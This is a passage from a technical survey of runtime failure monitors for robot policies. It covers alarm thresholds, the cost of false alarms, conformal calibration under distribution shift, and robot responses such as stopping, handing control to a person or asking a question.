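A target such as 10% is arbitrary unless it reflects what misses and false alarms cost. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. It is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms brings at least this many extra percentage points of detection:

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}}{\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}}$$

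In the earlier example, 5% of runs fail, a false alarm takes an operator one minute and a broken glass takes 30. The ratio is 0.63, so the threshold should be fairly low. For plastic cups, a miss takes only five minutes, so the ratio is 3.8 and the threshold should be higher. Learn then Test also works for average losses, such as operator time, provided the loss from a single run has an upper limit.

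Lyu and colleagues chose the threshold for SentryVLA's Mahalanobis-distance alarm by maximising the detection rate minus twice the false-alarm rate. They state that this alarm has no conformal guarantee. In 600 simulated runs, it flagged 156 of 259 failures and three of 341 successes. It also flagged all 65 runs in which the robot reached an unsafe state.

The relative weight that a factor of two gives to false alarms and missed failures depends on the failure rate. With 43% of runs failing, as here, a false alarm counts as about 1.5 times as bad as a missed failure. If only 5% of runs failed, the same factor would make a missed failure count as 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who improves the policy should therefore recalculate the factor.

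The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the robot does in response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied the simplest response, in which the robot stops, resets the scene and starts again. Stopping a doomed run early saves the time it would have wasted, while stopping a good run costs a reset and another attempt. The two balance at a break-even false-alarm rate of

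$$f^* = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{d \times \text{time saved per detected failure}}{\text{extra cost of a false alarm}}$$

Suppose 5% of runs fail, a failed run lasts one minute, a successful run lasts half a minute and a reset takes one minute. A detector that recognised every failure at the start would save one minute per failure. A false alarm at the start would add about 1.1 minutes, because the robot has to reset and begin again. If the false-alarm rate is above 4.8%, the operator would therefore be better off without a monitor.

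In their simulations with two VLAs, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that the highest acceptable false alarm rate was only 2.0 to 3.3%, even for a perfect detector. The limit is lower for real monitors, which detect fewer failures and detect them later. None of the real monitors they tested was better than never intervening, although most were acceptable by standard measures of detection and timing. A conformal target of 5 or 10%, which is common in this research, would be too high for a robot like those they simulated.

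This calculation includes only time and resets. If stopping the robot would also prevent a broken glass that takes 30 minutes to clean up, the time saved per detected failure in the example rises from one minute to 31. The extra time lost to a false alarm also rises, to about 2.7 minutes, because the replacement attempt might break a glass too. The break-even rate is then about 61%, so stopping would be worthwhile even with very frequent false alarms, as long as the alarm comes before the glass breaks.

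## How calibration fails when conditions change

Engineers set an alarm threshold using recorded runs that resemble the robot's current work, but conditions can change within days if someone buys taller glasses, the afternoon sun reaches the table, or a software update replaces the policy. The monitor keeps using the old threshold, but its false alarm rate may no longer match the engineer's 5% or 10% target.

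### What changes between calibration and use

Ward and colleagues list changing surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons why conformal guarantees don't strictly hold once a robot is in use. Calibration also fails when the policy is retrained, because the new policy computes different embeddings and their distances to the old ones are no longer meaningful. The threshold must then be reset using new calibration runs.

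New tasks are a particular problem because they have no recorded successful runs yet, so engineers have to take the threshold from familiar tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calls this standard practice and says that exchangeability then holds only approximately.

Calibration can fail in a new setting if the calibration runs are too similar to one another. Using only the highest score from each run deals with the correlation between time steps, but runs from the same afternoon still share the same light, table and camera position. If an engineer records ten runs in each of five kitchens, the conformal formula counts 50 observations. That count is reasonable for predicting the next run in one of those kitchens. For a sixth kitchen, there are effectively only five observations, and if kitchens are exchangeable, the sixth has a one in six chance of having higher typical scores than all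 the others.

The monitor's interventions can also change the data. If a robot slows down whenever its score is high, it reaches different states from those in recordings made without a monitor. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) study this problem in teams of robots that keep a safety margin for errors in their estimates. Changing the margin changes the robots' paths and therefore the errors, which may then require another margin. Engineers therefore generally can't calibrate such a margin from old recordings alone.

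These changes can have two effects. Under covariate shift, the robot meets a different mix of inputs, but each input is as likely to lead to success as before. Under concept shift, the same input leads to a different outcome.

The earlier example of mugs and tumblers illustrates covariate shift. The false-alarm rate was 2.5% for opaque mugs and 40% for glass tumblers, or 10% overall when 80% of the work involved mugs. If a household uses equal numbers of each, the overall rate rises to about 21%, although neither object has changed.

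Worn gripper pads can cause concept shift. The camera images look the same as before, so the risk score stays the same, but more cups slip. When the stated failure risk is 5%, the actual risk may now be 20%. Checking the images won't reveal this, so the engineer has to count dropped cups.

### A worked example of a shifted score

Suppose the highest score in each successful run follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then triggers false alarms in 5% of successful runs. If the robot moves to a brighter room, where the mean rises to 1, the threshold is only 0.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 26% of successful runs trigger false alarms.

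A general bound limits how bad this can get. The total-variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold $q$ therefore satisfies

$$P_{\text{new}}(S>q) \;\le\; P_{\text{old}}(S>q) + d_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

For these two normal distributions the distance is 0.38, so the bound is 43%. The true rate is much lower because the bound allows for the largest change in the probability of any event. The probability of a score above 0.5 changes most, rising from 31% to 69%, whereas the probability of a score above 1.645 rises by only 21 percentage points.

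The bound also doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. If the mean fell by 1 instead, the bound would still be 43%, but the false-alarm rate would drop to 0.4%. The engineer doesn't know the distance for a new room, so the bound is more useful for understanding the problem than for setting a threshold.

### When the alarm stays silent

Low scores on failed runs are a worse problem than extra false alarms, which are easy to notice. Suppose failed runs had a mean score of 3 at first, so the threshold of 1.645 caught 91% of them. In a new kitchen, the policy misclassifies glass tumblers as mugs and grips them with high confidence. The mean score for failed runs drops to 0.5, and the threshold now catches 13% of them. Suppose also that the share of runs that fail rises from 5% to 40%, while the scores of successful runs stay the same.

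| Per 1,000 runs | Old kitchen | New kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 400 |
| Failures caught | 46 | 50 |
| Failures missed | 4 | 350 |
| False alarms | 48 | 30 |
| All alarms | 93 | 80 |

The robot fails eight times as often but triggers fewer alarms, so anyone judging it by its alarm log would conclude that it was doing slightly better.

Some uncertainty scores stop predicting failure when conditions change. When Lee and Har tested π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO scenes with moved objects, the spread of sampled actions had an AUROC of 0.484, slightly worse than guessing. Their perturbation method reached 0.640 on the same scenes. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, a black rectangle over part of the image cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. The disagreement between actions for slightly shifted images identified the steps just before failure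 with an AUROC of only 0.496.

A probe of OpenVLA's internal activations did far better in that test, with an AUROC of 0.972, but the researchers had trained it on runs with the same rectangle, tasks and starting positions. When they shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.689. Oddly, 43 of 100 unaltered runs failed but none of 100 runs with changed colours did, which makes the study's figures harder to trust.

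### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers knew about this problem before robots used large policies. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared uncertainty methods on increasingly corrupted images and other shifted data. Calibration generally got worse as the shift grew, even for classifiers that were well calibrated on normal images. Ensembles performed best overall.

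Conformal prediction has the same weakness. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) had image classifiers output a set of possible labels for each image, with a threshold meant to include the correct label 80% of the time. They then changed the images' appearance and added noise. The table gives the share of sets that still included the correct label. The noise levels differ between datasets, so only comparisons along a row are meaningful.

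| Dataset | Weakest change shown | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 72% | 37% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 76% | 52% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 75% | 67% | 56% |

Calibrating on labelled images from the changed conditions restored the 80% coverage but enlarged the prediction sets. For the strongest change to CIFAR-10, the average set contained five of the ten labels. The sets reflected the classifier's uncertainty accurately, but a robot could do little with the information that an object might be any of five things.

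### Evidence from robot monitors

Monitors for robot policies show similar errors. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* reports that the false-alarm target for VLA-TuG held on unseen tasks in 40 to 86% of certified experiments, depending on the target.

*SAFECAST* tested the SAFE detector on a real arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. It evaluated the detector by F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With the policy π0, SAFE scored 0.41, while labeling every run a failure would have scored 0.73.

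That comparison is a little unfair to SAFE, because its figure is an average over nine thresholds, from very strict to very loose, and strict thresholds catch few failures by design. The 0.73 implies that about 58% of the runs failed. At that failure rate, random alarms at the nine intended rates would average about 0.50, which is still better than SAFE. The detector scored much higher with another policy, π0-FAST, reaching 0.75, but calling every run a failure would have scored 0.77.

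### Is a VLA's confidence calibrated?

The probabilities that a policy assigns to its own actions can be miscalibrated even when conditions have not changed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested four VLAs that output actions as tokens on the standard LIBERO tasks. Before the robot moved, Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treated the result as the chance of completing the task.

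OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on tasks where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA did not clearly show this pattern, perhaps because their tokens represent compressed movements instead of individual parts of an action.

Calibration also changed during a run. For OpenVLA, it improved until about halfway and then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that the policy can still be confident about its next movement after an irreversible mistake. A change in how long the robot spends on each stage of a task could therefore worsen calibration, even if the objects stayed the same.

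Zollo and Zemel found that averaging OpenVLA's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced its calibration error by up to about 40%. The error also differed by up to a factor of two between parts of an action, such as turning the wrist and closing the gripper, so correcting each part separately reduced the overall error by almost 20% in some cases. They ran these tests only in simulation and mostly on the kinds of tasks the policies had been trained for.

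Flow policies have no token probabilities, so *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence from the policy's internal features. It assigns each moment in the successful demonstrations a random string of +1s and −1s and trains a small network to reproduce that string. If the same situation occurs $n$ times with different strings, the network's best single output is their average, whose mean square is about $1/n$. A large output therefore indicates a rare situation. A simple formula then converts the output into a probability of success.

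On the standard LIBERO tasks, the policy π0.5 succeeded in about 91% of runs. Always predicting the average success rate gave a calibration error of 0.017, lower than VLAConf's 0.062. But a constant prediction can't distinguish failed runs from successful ones, which VLAConf did with an AUROC of 0.876.

Huang and colleagues also report good results on altered LIBERO scenes, but they first refitted the formula on labelled runs from each altered test set. The results therefore show how well recalibration works, not how accurate the old calibration remains when conditions change. Even after refitting, π0.5's confidence seems to have been much too high in a few failures under changed lighting and instructions.

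On a real arm, VLAConf's probabilities were no better than predicting each task's success rate every time. The table compares the Brier scores of the two methods, where lower is better.

| Task | Successful runs | VLAConf | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

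The constant prediction has an unfair advantage because it is set to the exact success rate, which nobody knows beforehand. A confidence estimate that follows each run should still clearly beat it.

### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. For a probability of success, the engineer takes the network's log-odds $z$, divides them by a number $T$ and converts the result back:

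$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A network with $z = 4$ is 98% confident. If runs with that output succeed only 88% of the time, setting $T = 2$ lowers the confidence to match. Platt scaling, a related method that Huang and colleagues use, fits a slope and an offset instead of a single number.

Both methods need labelled runs from the conditions in which the robot will work. If the success rate at $z = 4$ drops to 60% in a new room, $T$ should be about 10, but the robot will keep using $T = 2$. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped on data similar to the training data but fell behind other methods as the data became less similar. Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't help if failed runs score as high as successful ones.

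### Reweighting the old runs

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. Under covariate shift, the ideal weight for an input $x$ is the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration runs used mugs and 20 used tumblers, but the robot will now handle both equally often. The engineer weights each mug run by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each tumbler run by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, then sets the threshold from the weighted runs.

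Uneven weights reduce the effective number of runs, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, from 100 to 64 in this example. If 95% of the new work involved tumblers, it would be about 22, because the threshold would depend almost entirely on the 20 tumbler runs. If none of the calibration runs had used a tumbler, no weighting would help, because the old data must contain every kind of input that the robot will meet.

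For camera images, the engineer has to estimate the density ratio. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how far a recorded motion is from its nearest neighbours in the old and new data, then raise the ratio of the two distances to the power of the number of dimensions. This is risky with large embeddings because in 100 dimensions, a distance ratio of only 1.1 gives a weight of about 14,000. Wang and colleagues limit the weights to a fixed range, which makes them more stable but less exact.

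Reweighting also doesn't correct concept shift. No weighting of runs with new gripper pads will reproduce runs with worn ones. Siahkali and colleagues point out that the method can fail even when only the appearance of each type of object changes, because an image that used to be labeled "cat" may now more often be labeled "dog".

### Error bounds that grow with distance

Weights can also depend on how close each old observation is to the new one. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, use such weights to bound the error of a learned dynamics model. They give an old observation at distance $d$ from the new one the weight $\rho^d$, where $\rho$ is at most 1. They give the new observation a weight of 1 and treat its error as infinite.

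With 100 calibration observations, $\rho = 0.5$ and a permitted error rate of 10%, the bound changes like this:

| Distance to all calibration observations | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91st smallest |
| 1 | 92nd smallest |
| 2 | 94th smallest |
| 3 | 98th smallest |
| 4 | Infinite |

At a distance of 4, the old observations have a total weight of 6.25. The bound is finite only if that weight is at least 9, so here it is infinite, and the robot should treat its prediction as worthless. Srinivasan and colleagues also train a network to predict how large the model's errors will be in each state, and the conformal step scales the network's output. Their planner stays farther from obstacles where the bound is large and prefers routes where the bound is small.

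The guarantee subtracts an amount for the remaining shift:

$$P(\text{error within bound}) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \sum_i \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(S^i, S^{\text{test}}\big)$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ is the weight of observation $i$ after scaling all weights to sum to 1. The distance measures how much the distribution of the scores changes if observation $i$ and the new case swap places. Giving distant observations little weight keeps the sum small if errors change smoothly from place to place, but they may not, because a centimetre can separate a firm grip from a miss. The engineer also can't calculate the sum without knowing the new distribution. In addition, the permitted errors add up over a plan.

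### Thresholds for a bounded shift

If the engineer can put an upper limit on the size of a shift, a more cautious threshold can preserve the guarantee. For a shift with a total-variation distance of at most 0.03 and a target of 5% false alarms, the engineer would set the threshold for 2%. If the distance could reach 0.05, only an infinite threshold is certain to work. This method could not have handled the brighter room, where the distance was 0.38.

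Putting an upper bound on the change in the score itself is often more practical. If no run's score rises by more than 1, adding 1 to the threshold keeps the false-alarm rate from rising. Cherenson and Panagou use the same reasoning for their safety margins. They calculate how much a new margin could change the errors, add that amount, and collect new runs. In the brighter room, a threshold of 2.645 brings false alarms back to 5%. But if the scores of failed runs don't rise too, the detection rate falls from 91% to 64%.

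In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) used a simulated F-16 to test software that predicts the aircraft's speed, adds a conformal error margin and adjusts the throttle if the speed might leave the permitted range. In the hardest test, with a changed aerodynamic model, noise and delays, the aircraft met the requirement in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 15 using a simpler limit on throttle changes and 12 using the policy alone.

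Chance could explain the difference between 19 and 15. Beirami and Islam also describe widening the margin for a bounded shift as optional and do not say how large a shift they assumed, so the test provides little evidence about the widening itself.

*SAFECAST* trains and calibrates the detector on runs collected with deliberately added clutter, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions. This raised the F1 score on the real arm from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST. For π0, calling every run a failure would still have scored higher than the detector. The changes need to resemble those the robot will meet, and the paper states that its method does not restore the conformal guarantee.

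New calibration runs also need careful labeling. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* warns against calibrating a monitor on runs in which the robot closes a box but damages its lid, because the monitor may then raise no alarm when the robot damages another lid.

### Updating the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal inference does not require the engineer to predict the shift. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). For a false-alarm target $\alpha$, the monitor keeps a working level $\alpha_t$ and updates it after each successful run:

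$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the run triggered a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. The next threshold is the one that would give a false-alarm rate of $\alpha_{t+1}$ on the calibration runs.

With a target of 5% and $\gamma = 0.01$, each false alarm lowers the working level by 0.95 percentage points and each successful run without an alarm raises it by 0.05, so one false alarm offsets 19 such runs. In the brighter room, the working level has to fall from 5% to about 0.4%, which would take roughly 50 successful runs.

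The average false-alarm rate approaches the target in the long run, however the data change. But after 1,000 successful runs with these settings, the theorem guarantees only that the average is within about 10 percentage points of the target. The rule can also temporarily disable the monitor. If a false alarm occurs when the working level is 0.4%, the level drops below zero and the threshold becomes infinite. The monitor then can't raise an alarm until about 11 more runs have succeeded.

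The greater difficulty is that the update requires knowing whether each alarm was false, and if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded. An operator could reasonably let some flagged runs continue when the robot is handling plastic cups, but not when someone's hand is in the way.

An engineer could apply the same rule to missed failures, updating after each failure. If a robot breaks a glass once in 1,000 one-minute runs, it gets one update about every 17 hours of operation. Twenty updates would require more than 300 hours and 20 broken glasses, and the lighting may have changed again by then. Adaptive thresholds therefore suit frequent, minor errors that people can check quickly.

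### Why no method can guarantee every input

An operator would like a guarantee for the scene in front of the robot, such as "the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for this glass in this light". Even when conditions don't change, no useful method can guarantee this for every scene unless it makes assumptions about the data. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved versions of this result for prediction sets, and the argument for alarms is similar.

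1. Pick a scene $x$. Camera images vary so finely that the calibration runs almost certainly don't include exactly this one.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except in a tiny region around $x$, where successful runs get enormous scores. If the region covers one run in a million, 500 calibration runs have only a 0.05% chance of including it. The engineer can't tell the two worlds apart.
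3. A guarantee without assumptions must hold in the second world too. The threshold at $x$ must therefore be higher than those enormous scores about 95% of the time.
4. The data look the same in both worlds, so the threshold must be just as high in the first world. The same argument applies to almost every other scene.

About 95% of the time, the monitor would therefore be unable to raise an alarm, however high the score. It would do no better than a monitor that ignored the score and raised alarms at random in 5% of runs.

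Guarantees can also be made for groups of scenes. If the engineer names the groups beforehand, each one needs its own threshold and at least 19 successful runs for a 5% target, so ten types of object in three kinds of lighting would require at least 570 successful runs. Covering every conceivable group is much harder. In *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues showed that for groups above a minimum size, essentially no method does better than setting a much stricter overall target. To guarantee 5% for every group that makes up at least a tenth of runs, the overall rate would have to be 0.5%, which requires at least 199 successful runs and a very high threshold.

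### Claims that remain possible

An engineer can still guarantee an average false-alarm rate for runs like the calibration runs, provided they specify the objects, rooms, lighting, policy version and camera positions used in those runs. For other conditions, the engineer can report measured rates, such as "6 false alarms in 80 successful runs with the blinds open", but should not call them guarantees.

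A short supervised trial can also show whether an old threshold still works after a change. If the false-alarm rate is still 5%, the chance of four or more false alarms in 20 successful runs is less than 2%. If the rate has risen to 26%, as in the brighter room, the chance is about 80%. Four or more false alarms are a good reason to recalibrate before the robot works alone, although three or fewer do not prove that the threshold is right.

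This trial counts only successful runs, so it would not reveal whether the monitor misses failures. The engineer also has to stage some failures where they can do no harm, for example with plastic copies of the new glasses. If a monitor used to catch 91% of failures and its detection rate has not changed, it would catch 14 or fewer of 20 staged failures less than 1% of the time.

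## Choosing what the robot does when the score rises

When an alarm goes off, the robot needs a response that takes effect in time and causes no new harm. The table compares six responses for the robot in the earlier braking example (speed 1.5 m/s, reaction time 0.4 seconds, braking deceleration 3 m/s²). The times that depend on people are rough assumptions.

| Response | Time from camera image to effect | How it can do harm |
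|---|---|---|
| Plan again from a new image | 0.5 to 0.7 s | The new plan may contradict the old one |
| Slow down to 0.25 m/s | 0.8 s | Weaker movements can spoil a grasp or a balance correction |
| Stop | 0.9 s | The robot may fall, drop its load or trap someone |
| Switch to a simpler controller | 0.4 s plus the manoeuvre | The controller may not cope with the robot's current state |
| Hand over control | 2 to 10 s | The person may be distracted or misread the situation |
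| Ask a question | 5 to 30 s | The robot has to wait safely, and the answer may be wrong |

A robot can combine these responses, and it makes sense to slow down before calling for help. In the five seconds an operator might need to take over, the robot would travel 7.5 m at full speed but only 1.25 m at 0.25 m/s.

A response is worthwhile if it lowers the risk enough to justify the time it takes. If a question takes half a minute of an operator's time and a broken glass takes 30 minutes to deal with, asking saves time on average when it lowers the chance of breakage by more than 1.7 percentage points. For a plastic cup that takes five minutes to deal with, asking has to lower the chance by more than 10 points. Handing over control helps only if the person does better than the policy. In Keller and colleagues' tests, a stronger policy stood in for the human, and it did not always do better.

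### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good default for an arm that is bolted to a table, holds nothing and touches nobody, but other robots need power and control to stay safe.

- A humanoid that freezes in the middle of a step topples like a pole. A pole with its weight 1 m above the ground and a lean of 5° reaches 45° in about 0.9 seconds.
- A drone that cuts its motors 2 m above the floor lands 0.6 seconds later at about 6 m/s.
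- An arm that brakes at 3 m/s² tilts the water in a glass by 17°. Braking at 10 m/s² can raise the friction that the gripper needs to hold a half-kilogram glass from 4.9 to 7 newtons, so the glass may slip.
- An arm that locks its joints while it presses on someone's hand keeps the hand trapped.

These robots need a fallback manoeuvre instead. The humanoid can put its foot down and crouch, the drone can land, and the arm can lower the glass to the table. Lowering the glass by 30 cm at 0.25 m/s takes 1.2 seconds, or 1.6 seconds including the reaction time. LM-X's warnings came an average of 1.54 seconds before the onset of failure, which is early enough to stop but slightly too late to finish lowering the glass.

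The fallback should also not depend on the part of the system that caused the alarm. If a drone can no longer determine its position from its camera, a command to hover would rely on the faulty position estimate. A slow descent that uses only the gyroscopes and a height sensor would be safer, provided nobody is underneath.

### Handing over to a person

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) designed a robot that calls for help when its situation is novel or risky. Novelty is the variance of the actions that an ensemble of policies proposes. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task, in which later success counts for less. The risk score lets the robot ask for help in familiar but delicate moments, such as threading a ring over a cylinder.

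The engineer chooses a budget, for example requests for help at 1% of steps, and the software sets each threshold at the value that 1% of previously visited states exceeded. After a request, the person keeps control until the risk falls below the median risk of those states and the policy's proposed action is close to the person's own. Because this rule is stricter than the one for requesting help, control switches less often.

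In simulation, the robot learned the ring task partly from the corrections people made. It then succeeded alone in 73 of 100 runs, compared with 57 if a person had decided when to step in and 49 if the robot used only one of the two scores. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 runs. A run lasted about 106 steps, so even a 1% budget led to 1.35 requests per run.

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

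$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of handovers, $I$ is the number of actions the person takes in each, and $L$ is the time lost in switching control there and back, measured in steps. During training, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 handovers and 43.6 human actions per run. SafeDAgger, an older method, averaged 3.89 handovers and 19.8 actions. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less of a burden only if each switch takes more than about eight steps.

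Ten people also supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for the next best method, and the players found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. Each robot still spent an average of 26 of its 350 steps waiting for help, so a real robot would need a safe way to wait.

Handing over control is harder during a delicate task. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that returns control to the surgeon when the diffusion policies in an ensemble disagree too much. A statistical test compares the disagreement with its usual level, at 5% significance.

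The system detected a poor camera angle and a movement of the artificial tissue after the needle had gone in. But when the simulated robot dropped the needle at step 8, the alarm did not come until step 30, perhaps because the tissue and the instrument largely hid the needle. The delay may be longer in real surgery, because the detector used the highest disagreement across 12 runs and a surgeon would have only one run. Empleo and colleagues let the policy continue after each alarm, so the tests do not show whether a surgeon could take over safely.

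Their second safeguard, a control barrier function, does not use uncertainty. It keeps the needle inside an ellipsoid around the stitch by limiting its outward speed to

$$v_{\max} = \alpha\,(1 - s^2)$$

Here $s$ is the needle's distance from the centre as a share of the distance to the edge in the same direction, and the engineer chooses $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 10 mm/s, the limit is 7.5 mm/s halfway to the edge, 1.9 mm/s at nine tenths of the way and zero at the edge. The limit works only if the robot follows velocity commands quickly. The simulator could run such a control loop only once a second, so Empleo and colleagues tested the filter on a recorded motion.

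### Asking a question

Sometimes the robot can carry out the task, but it is unclear what the person wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a system called KnowNo. A language model lists up to four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each. Conformal prediction then sets a minimum probability, and the robot asks for help if more than one option exceeds it.

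Suppose the minimum is 0.2 and someone says "place the bowl in the microwave". If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot asks which one. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot picks up the plastic bowl. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on the lowest probability that the model gave a correct step in each task, much as a monitor can be calibrated on the highest score of each run.

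A real robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that its instructions only partly revealed. With a target success rate of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever step they choose.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop that last assumption. Their robot draws ten action sequences from its policy, and a world model predicts the outcome of each. One vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, and another judges which descriptions match the instruction. The response depends on which options conformal prediction keeps:

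- If one action remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person to clarify the instruction.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movement, and a small additional network learns from the correction.

They tested this with a real arm that put a cup into one of two bins, using 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions.

| Method | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
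|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Choosing among actions without calibration | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated choice with questions | 85% | 65% |
| Same, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

The last row averages 85%, which matches the target, but with 20 trials per cell the difference between 50% and 65% is only three runs. Human intervention took up 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when ensemble disagreement triggered the requests. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step, which understates the time people spend reading and answering.

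The method assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are correct. If the world model wrongly predicts that the cup lands in the bin, the robot can act with confidence and miss.

### Should the kind of uncertainty decide the response?

The bin-sorting robot asks a question when the instruction is ambiguous and requests training when its policy is not good enough. This suggests a general rule that robots should respond differently to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on a simulated arm that lifts a cube.

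The "aleatoric" score is the Mahalanobis distance between the current sensor readings and normal ones. When it is high, the robot replaces the reading with an average of five new ones. The "epistemic" score comes from five networks that predict how the readings will change after an action. When their average prediction is far from the actual change, the robot reduces its actions by 30%. The networks were trained on noisy readings paired with the correct changes, so that sensor noise alone would hardly raise the epistemic score.

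The table gives success rates over 1,000 runs per method and condition.

| Method | Normal | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Always average new readings | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Always reduce actions | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Either score triggers both responses | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
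| Each score triggers its own response | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

Separate responses did best in every disturbed condition. With the heavier cube, the combined trigger did 2.3 percentage points worse than no response. That gap is only about one standard error, but the combined trigger also did worse than no response under the three other changes of weight or friction, by up to 3.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Constantly reducing the actions lowered performance by 11.4 points under normal conditions, which shows that even a mild response can do harm.

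Kumar and colleagues attribute the combined trigger's poor result to needless averaging of accurate readings, which happened on 17.2% of steps. This doesn't fully explain the result, because averaging on every step lowered success with the heavy cube by 7.6 points, yet the combined trigger, which averaged on far fewer steps, scored 14.1 points below separate responses. It is also odd that averaging accurate readings does any harm. One possible reason is that the simulated repair adds fresh noise to the true state before averaging, which would make a perfect reading worse.

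The repair would be much less effective on a real robot, because it draws five readings from the simulator's true state at a single instant. A real robot would have to average readings from different moments. At 20 readings per second, five readings span 0.2 seconds, so their average lags 5 cm behind an object moving at 0.5 m/s. That lag is as large as the position noise in the test. Kumar and colleagues suggest using a Kalman filter or a learned noise filter instead, but they tested neither.

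The names of the scores are also questionable. VLA-FAIL uses the same Mahalanobis distance as the "aleatoric" score to detect unfamiliar inputs, which most researchers would call epistemic uncertainty. If someone puts the cube in an unusual place, the "aleatoric" score should rise even though the sensors work perfectly, and taking new readings will not lower it. The robot-arm tests changed only noise, weight and friction, so they don't show whether the score can distinguish an unfamiliar scene from a bad sensor. The evidence that the two scores are nearly independent, a correlation of 0.048, comes from pedestrian-tracking videos, not the arm.

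The experiment therefore supports using separate detectors for sensor faults and changed dynamics, each with a suitable repair. It provides much weaker evidence about aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in general.

When Kumar and colleagues set the second score's threshold from individually sampled transitions, it caused false alarms on more than 98% of normal steps, because prediction errors were five to ten times larger once the robot was running. Setting the threshold from 300 consecutive steps of normal operation, with a 50% margin, reduced false alarms to below 1% of normal steps.

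### Can a robot tell the two kinds apart?

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, give a good example of why the distinction would be useful. If a photograph clearly shows an unfamiliar object, a person may be able to name it. If something hides the object, a person can't name it either, and the camera should take another picture.

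One study tested whether estimates separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by changing one kind at a time. Training on less data should raise only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling some of the labels should raise only the aleatoric one. No method fully passed both tests. With one common approach, the epistemic estimate had a correlation above 0.725 with the added label noise. With a better method, the aleatoric estimate still had a correlation of about 0.6 with the uncertainty caused by scarce data.

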